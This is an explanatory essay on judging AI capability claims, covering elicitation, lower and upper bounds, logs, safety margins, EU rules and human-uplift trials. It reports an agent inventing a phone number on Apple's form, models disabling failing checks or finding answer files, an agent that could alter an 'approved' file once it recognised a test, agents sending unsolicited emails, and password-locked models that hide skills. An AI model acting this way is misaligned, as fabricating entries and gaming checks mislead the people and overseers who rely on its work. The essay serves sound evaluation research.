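- make trial runs first
- report the cost

Almost every earlier test surveyed lacked a clear definition of the ability, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability.

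In their own test, an AI agent put a simple iPhone app in Apple's App Store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, had a virtual Mac with broad permissions and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

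### The stated claim

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could handle the paperwork of publishing an app, so they asked for a simple one and counted the run as a success if the app reached the store. That criterion suits their question but would be a poor one for a claim about software quality. The app was published even though its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has obvious formatting errors.

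Much of the argument over Carlini's compiler has been blamed on unclear claims. Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what earlier agents could do, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would write, so both groups could be right.

The claim should also cover only what happened in the run. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run is no evidence that the agent could handle a rejection, which many human developers have to do.

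### The resource set

A report's footnotes and setup details often contain part of the resource set R. Kapoor and colleagues write that they kept OpenClaw's defaults apart from the prompt, the permissions and how often the agent checked for news from Apple. In a footnote, they add that they set up a second agent to verify the outputs. This may have made no difference, but a verifier can catch mistakes that would otherwise make a run fail, so a reviewer should add it to R. The reviewer should also add the eight hours of human work and $50 spent preparing the environment, and the two trial runs that exposed faults in the setup.

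The main run cost about $1,000 in total. Waiting for Apple cost $35 an hour at first, but this fell to $3 an hour after the agent, without any prompting, handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400, and a strict limit of $1,000 would have ended the run after little more than a day.

A reviewer also needs to know which setups the tester tried and dropped. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute's researchers use for these experiments. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot, and guard against test data leaking into the development of the setup. During the work, they look for and fix gross failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and go through the prompting techniques that might help. They then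 report the results in a common format, including the methods that didn't work.

The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The checklist lets a reviewer see how hard researchers looked for the best setup. It can't guarantee that they found it, and the institute describes elicitation as partly a craft.

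*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that includes AISI, recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. The tester explores with two to five items, adjusts the setup on 70 to 80% of the test items, and takes the final measurement on the remaining 20 to 30%, which nobody has looked at. According to the guidance, adjusting and measuring on the same items is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

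A demonstration with only one task can't be divided into tasks for debugging the setup and tasks for testing it. Kapoor and colleagues appear to have practiced the same task in their trial runs, stopping before submission, so their result is for a setup they had already debugged on that task. A different app or store might have exposed new faults.

### Testing the methods of elicitation

Some claims rest on a failure as well as a success. If a model books a flight with a browser and fails without one, the tester may conclude that the model needs the browser. The reviewer then has to ask whether the tester's methods would have revealed the ability to book a flight without a browser if the model had it.

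*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tests elicitation methods on models trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers can measure the skill by using the password, so they know how much a method should recover without it. They trained some models in the standard way and others with a new method, based on a technique called circuit-breaking, that hides the skill more robustly.

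On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters the signals inside the network while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the new kind. The results suggest that combining methods helps. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever the tester has the access to do it.

A report that a model can't write a certain kind of program is weak evidence if the tester tried only prompts, because fine-tuning might reveal the skill. With a password-locked model, the tester can enter the password to check whether the skill was there before fine-tuning, but an ordinary model has no password, so it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed the skill or taught it. Password-locked models also hide their skills because someone trained them to, and an ability that stays hidden for other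 reasons could be easier or harder to bring out.

### Human help

People stepped in five times during the app test. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to infrastructure or Apple's rules. Someone had to restart OpenClaw after it crashed, deal with security dialogs that Apple doesn't let software click through, and approve the release. The fifth intervention was avoidable, as the agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details it had already received. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent found another key where it was supposed to be and carried on.

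Kapoor and colleagues admit that attributing the crash to infrastructure was a judgement call. Whether it was the right call depends on whether the claim is about Opus 4.6 or the whole system. Opus 4.6 didn't cause the crash, but OpenClaw is part of the system, and anyone who left that system running unattended could have come back to find it stopped.

They also describe the lost login as a memory management problem rather than a capability gap, because the agent could log in once reminded. This is too generous if the claim is about long tasks, since much of the difficulty of a ten-day task is keeping track of things for ten days.

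All five interventions belong in the resource set, including the unavoidable ones. The run shows that the system can get a simple app into the store with a person on call.

### Logs

Apple's form had a field for a phone number. The agent had asked for help with the login, but here it made up a number from those reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the testers found out that the number was made up only when they went through the logs.

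The app reached the store, so the run still counts as a success by the stated criterion, but the run can't support a claim that the agent fills in official forms truthfully. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have made inventing a number seem better than asking for one.

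The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that they may have missed other notable behaviour in theirs. They published the logs so that other people could look. They also recommend monitoring during the run, because some mistakes need to be caught immediately. For example, agents in AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals for months, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

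NAAIMES advises testers to keep both the model's and the grader's logs, along with the model version, the provider and all the settings. Each log should be labeled as a debugging, tuning or final run. Without the labels, a reviewer can't tell whether the headline result came from a lucky debugging run.

### Cheating, and knowing that it's a test

NAAIMES lists several ways models have passed tests without solving the task. They have searched for the answers online, disabled the checks their program failed, or found a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Each of these takes some ability, but not the ability being claimed.

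Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Kapoor and colleagues still told their agent that it was being tested, partly because they think it is becoming impractical to hide this from capable models. They argue that this awareness is mainly a problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, and that success in a capability test demonstrates the capability whether or not the agent knew about the test.

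When the only way to pass a test is to do the task, a success is a lower bound on what the model can do with the resources it had, even if it knew about the test. For example, an agent that knows it is being tested still has to get a real app past Apple's reviewers. Knowing may have made it try harder, but then the announcement of the test was an effective prompt that other people could also use. The success may not be a good guide to how the model behaves when nobody mentions a test.

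The argument fails when recognising the test lets a model take a shortcut. Suppose the testers had built an imitation App Store in which an app counts as approved once a certain file contains the word "approved". An agent that thought the store was real would have little reason to look for that file, but one that recognised the imitation might find it and change it. Similarly, a model that recognises a question from a public benchmark can look for the published answers. Success in either case depends on the task being a test, so it sets no lower bound on the model's ability to do the same job elsewhere.

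To prevent cheating, NAAIMES suggests disconnecting the internet when the task doesn't need it and sealing off the test environment. A model can scan the logs for signs of cheating, as long as people check a sample of its verdicts. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still know that it is. If the scan finds a shortcut, the tester should remove it and run the test again, as Glazunov and Brand did with Naptime.

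Even on a real-world task, an agent with internet access may come across someone's solution to that exact task, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that this can be hard to distinguish from general competence.

### Prior exposure: the enzyme dispute

The answer can also reach a model before the test starts, through its training data or the people who write the prompt. Biologists argued about both possibilities in the autumn of 2026.

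On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced an enzyme system that Claude had found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing method, was first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They started from over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that make DNA copies of RNA), selected 3,500 systems for a closer look, and wrote reports on 20. The announced system, from viruses that infect bacteria, combines a known enzyme with a neighbouring gene and a long row of repeated DNA. Anthropic believes that Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the protein that the neighbouring gene encodes.

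Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his work contained "essentially the same finding". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had studied these enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used that research to train later models.

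Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team could not see them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He finds it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

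Anthropic's documents describe the human contribution differently. According to the announcement, humans contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, describes a search that ran without human intervention and ended in reports for human reviewers, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The claim of autonomy therefore fits the search much better than it fits the finished result.

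Outside scientists disagreed about how much this matters. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had really changed, because the agents had taken a broad instruction and determined on their own what was important in the data.

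Who saw the repeats first matters for credit, but the earlier work by Mestre's team weakens the lower bound on the agents' capabilities only if it got into their training data or prompt. Anthropic denies that it trained on the conversations, and no public evidence contradicts this. The influence of informal knowledge is harder to rule out. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us" know about these systems, so the people who designed the search may have had a good idea of where to look.

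The exact prompt would be better evidence of how much humans directed the search than anyone's description of it. An instruction to look for unusual DNA beside reverse transcriptases would reveal far more of the answer than an instruction to look for new molecular machines. Someone could also repeat the search with the broader instruction and an older model whose training ended before Mestre's team noticed the repeats. A success would largely answer both objections, but a failure would provide little evidence because the older model might just be worse at biology.

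The dispute is also about the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports one biologist's objection that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody yet knows what this system does. Human scientists found in laboratory tests that the repeats were a template for short RNA molecules during an infection, which suggests that they have some function. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". The evidence supports only the claim that Claude agents, given a prompt by experts and a large database, can pick out a pattern that specialists consider worth investigating.

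### Scoring

Apple's reviewers approved an app with a sound switch that didn't work, either because they never pressed it or because they didn't mind. We therefore can't tell from their approval whether an app's sound switch works.

Ahmed Mahran develops this point into a formal theory in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If an evaluator can't tell two things apart, it has to treat them alike. A pass can therefore show at most that a system draws the distinctions its evaluator draws, and it leaves open whether the system draws finer ones. More elicitation doesn't raise this limit, but an evaluator that draws finer distinctions does. Adding evaluators helps only if they notice something the first one misses, so ten more reviewers would add nothing if none of them pressed the sound switch.

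The theory also supports comparing several records of the same run. If a model controls one of them, such as its written reasoning, it can use that record to hide something only if none of the other records show it. The results are about the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for skill but not sufficient. For example, a program that repeats its input distinguishes all inputs but can't do anything useful.

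When another model grades the work, NAAIMES recommends comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. The sample should include control cases and known failures, because false passes can outnumber rare successes even when their rate is low. For open-ended work the human graders must be experts, which makes the check expensive. Few people other than molecular biologists could have judged whether the 20 reports on enzymes were good.

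### Repetition by others

Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat a test like theirs exactly. Apple may change its forms, and a later agent may find a description online of how this one succeeded. Other people can check the analysis using the published logs, but they can't find out from them whether a second run would succeed. In the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, the only account of a test often came from the people who had run it.

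Outsiders can usually check what agents made more easily than how they made it. Anyone can compile a program with Carlini's compiler, and biologists can look for the repeats in viral DNA. But to find out how much the agents did without help, outsiders need the logs or a new run by people with no stake in the result. Mestre's side of the enzyme dispute is also hard to check, because outsiders can't compare the two findings until his team publishes.

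A failed repetition needs checking as well. NAAIMES warns that hosting companies may run a model in compressed form or with faulty settings, so the same model can perform worse with one provider than another. It advises testers to try a few items first and compare the results with published scores. Even a failure in a fair test wouldn't refute the original success, since the app did reach the store. If a second team ran the app test once under the same conditions and failed, the combined record would be one success in two trials, and the 95% lower bound on the success rate would drop from 5% to about 2.5%.

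## What can be decided on a lower bound

A claim that passes all eight checks still establishes only a minimum. Suppose a developer has promised to restrict access to a model once its capability C reaches a danger threshold. If a demonstration sets a lower bound above the threshold, the model has crossed it and the developer must restrict access. If the lower bound is below the threshold, C could be on either side. To release the model without restrictions, the developer needs an upper bound below the threshold, which can't be established by successful demonstrations, however many there are.

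### Two decisions about one threshold

Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance, per attempt, of completing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for that result is 8.7%, which is above the threshold, so the restrictions apply. The developer doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 10% or 60%, or whether a better scaffold would raise it, because the decision would be the same.

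If another model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate in that setup is still 26%. The model would have to fail 59 consecutive attempts to bring this bound below 5%. Even then, the bound would apply only to p(M, e, x), the success rate with one strategy, whereas the threshold concerns the best strategy available.

A limit of 10 million tokens was too low for any model AISI tested to finish the attack. With that limit, a tester could have collected 59 failures even from Mythos Preview and declared it safe.

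### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and concludes that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement. High is the lower of two thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which focuses on harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A lower bound is enough to justify treating a model as High. The conclusion that the models fall short of High in self-improvement needs an upper bound, so its strength depends on how hard the testers tried to get better performance from them.

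OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a later model had reached the higher cybersecurity threshold, Critical. It did not claim that the model had reached it.

A developer can add protections once someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, or keep them in place until someone makes a good case that the capability is absent. Under the first policy, weak testing makes it easier to release a dangerous model. The second gives the developer a reason to test well, because weak testing makes release harder. But a developer who demanded strict proof of absence would have to restrict every model, because nobody can try every scaffold.

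AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's view that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and objects that the whole point of these evaluations is to set an upper bound. OpenAI is right that a test provides only a lower bound, but a decision to release a model requires an upper bound, as the objection implies. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach.

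### Adding a safety margin

Evaluators usually estimate a ceiling on a model's capability by adding a safety margin to its measured score, to allow for improvements that others might make later. If a model succeeds on 30% of a set of tasks, and evaluators judge that better elicitation could add at most 15 percentage points, they set the ceiling at 45%. A danger threshold of 50% would then allow release. That decision depends partly on the 15-point margin, which is a judgement about scaffolds and prompts that nobody has tried yet.

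METR published example guidelines for this in 2024. Evaluators first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They improve the setup on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
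| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

It makes sense to count spurious failures as successes when estimating an upper bound. If a little fine-tuning would remove a refusal, the refusal is poor evidence that the model is harmless. But the resulting score is not a lower bound, because it includes tasks the model never completed. An evaluator who wants both bounds should separately count the tasks the model completed.

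These rules would have caught some of the largest elicitation gaps in the earlier examples. The sentence missing from Naptime's original prompt, the missing documentation in the office tasks and the scaffold that returned output from only one of Sonnet 3.5's commands would probably count as spurious.

At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe their margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking this later by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the projected performance with what agents eventually achieve. It described its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

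To estimate roughly how much elicitation can improve performance, METR tested agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. In a simple scaffold, the original GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%, about the same gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

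METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a copy of the model trained on human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should train a model in basic instruction-following before they test it. It also took the result as tentative evidence that dramatic improvements are hard to get after that training.

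The 8-point increase would be a risky margin. METR tried a limited range of techniques without full access to the network, so its result is a lower bound on the elicitation gap. Using it as the margin would assume that nobody could do better than METR. In the same year, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests from the 0.05 that Meta had reported to 1.00. The original test would not have met METR's guidelines because it gave the model no tools, but the gain shows how much a margin may have to cover if the first setup is poor.

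### What the EU's code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has some of the most detailed current rules on elicitation. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is one way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those obligations took effect in August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later. The chapter with the elicitation rules covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

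Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers generally define risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that people might get around. The chapter requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but gives no figure for it.

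Developers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by changing the scaffold, tools and amount of compute or by fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation abilities of people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools they expect customers to use. This resembles Google DeepMind's proposal to measure elicitation against a motivated bad actor. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

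A restricted demonstration often gives the model fewer resources than a likely attacker would have, because the tester deliberately withholds some. If the model succeeds anyway, the developer can use the result to show that the model has reached a capability tier. If it fails, the developer has to test it again with everything such an attacker would have.

The developer must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold. New tools, a larger computing budget or better evaluation methods can require an updated report if they materially weaken that case. If the developer plans to release such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment first. It must generally update the report for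 its most capable models at least every six months.

The chapter also allows a developer to skip outside evaluation of a model that is similar to one already judged safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. But both scores are lower bounds, so the more capable model could score lower if testers elicited its capabilities less well. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring a wide enough margin for measurement errors and no known differences between the models that would materially increase the risk.

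METR (2025) carried the requirements for elicitation and safety margins into a template for developers' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's elicitation requirement with what eight developers reported about their tests. It lists methods such as flexible token limits, but such a list can't show whether a developer used the methods well enough to support an upper bound on capabilities.

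### When people fail with AI help

The results of trials that measure how much AI helps people are easy to misread as upper limits on what AI can do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted security challenges, and half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole challenge. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI.

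The trial measured what people got out of chatbots, which depended on the people as well as the AI, so its results don't establish that AI was little use for these challenges. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. On the easiest challenge, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. A difference of that size could matter a great deal, even though the trial was too small to confirm it.

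RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. People intervened only to deal with hung processes, so it would be a slight exaggeration to say that Claude Code solved the challenges alone. One model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target. RAND treats this as a warning about attackers, but it also means not every run started from scratch.

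RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest on 25 June, but Opus 4.6 had been available since February. The trial was already out of date at publication as a guide to what AI could do on these challenges, though its results were still correct for people using 2025 chatbots.

The retest used a different model and scaffold and left almost all the work to the agent, so it can't show which change mattered most. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges would show how much AI could already have done when the participants failed. An organisation deciding whether to fix known flaws doesn't need to wait for that experiment, because the retest already shows that automated attacks on weakly protected systems can be cheap.

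### A null result in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

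With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rate they saw without models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

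Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 stages, and a larger share of the people with models reached 21 of them. An analysis they added after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

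The trial does support a limited upper bound. Under its conditions, models from mid-2025 probably did not multiply the average novice's chance of success on a typical task by much more than 2.6. This should reassure anyone who feared that those models had already made laboratory work easy for ordinary beginners.

This bound doesn't cover the most skilled users, later models or better tools. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture for analysis. With more practice, participants might have gotten more help from the models, although the people who used them most did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, or of what models could do with additional scaffolding and tools.

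The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. Completing the core tasks therefore doesn't show that a novice could carry out the whole project, with or without AI.

RAND could easily retest its challenges because an agent can do all the work on a computer. Culturing cells takes a person or laboratory equipment, so updating this experiment would take another long trial. Until someone runs one, the 2025 result is poor evidence that a 2026 model needs no biological safeguards.

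### Dating a failure

Readers can judge these two trials because both publications name the models and give the dates. Many papers omit these details. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 papers for their audit of published evaluations, and only 18.4% of those they could check gave the date of testing. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied.

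The models in these papers also tend to lag behind the strongest ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the two on an index that combines many benchmarks, using 12,668 papers from the wider audit. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest public model at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

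The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date. For those, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. These papers may be unusually careful in other ways too, so the true gap for the rest could be larger.

Contrary to their expectation, Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions used models no further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did. The age of the model still matters more for a failure, because even the same model may succeed once someone builds a better scaffold. An old success remains true of the model that achieved it, and stronger models can probably match it.

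One proposed reporting checklist has 13 items. Its three core items are the exact model version, the capability a paper claims to measure and whether reasoning was switched on, which together would take about two sentences to report. Anyone who wants to use the result as a lower bound also needs the date, the tools and the budget.

For example, a summary of RAND's trial would still be accurate after the retest if it stated that between September 2025 and January 2026, people who had eight hours and used models such as GPT-5 as chatbots rarely completed the harder challenges. A summary stating that AI gives attackers no significant help would no longer be accurate.
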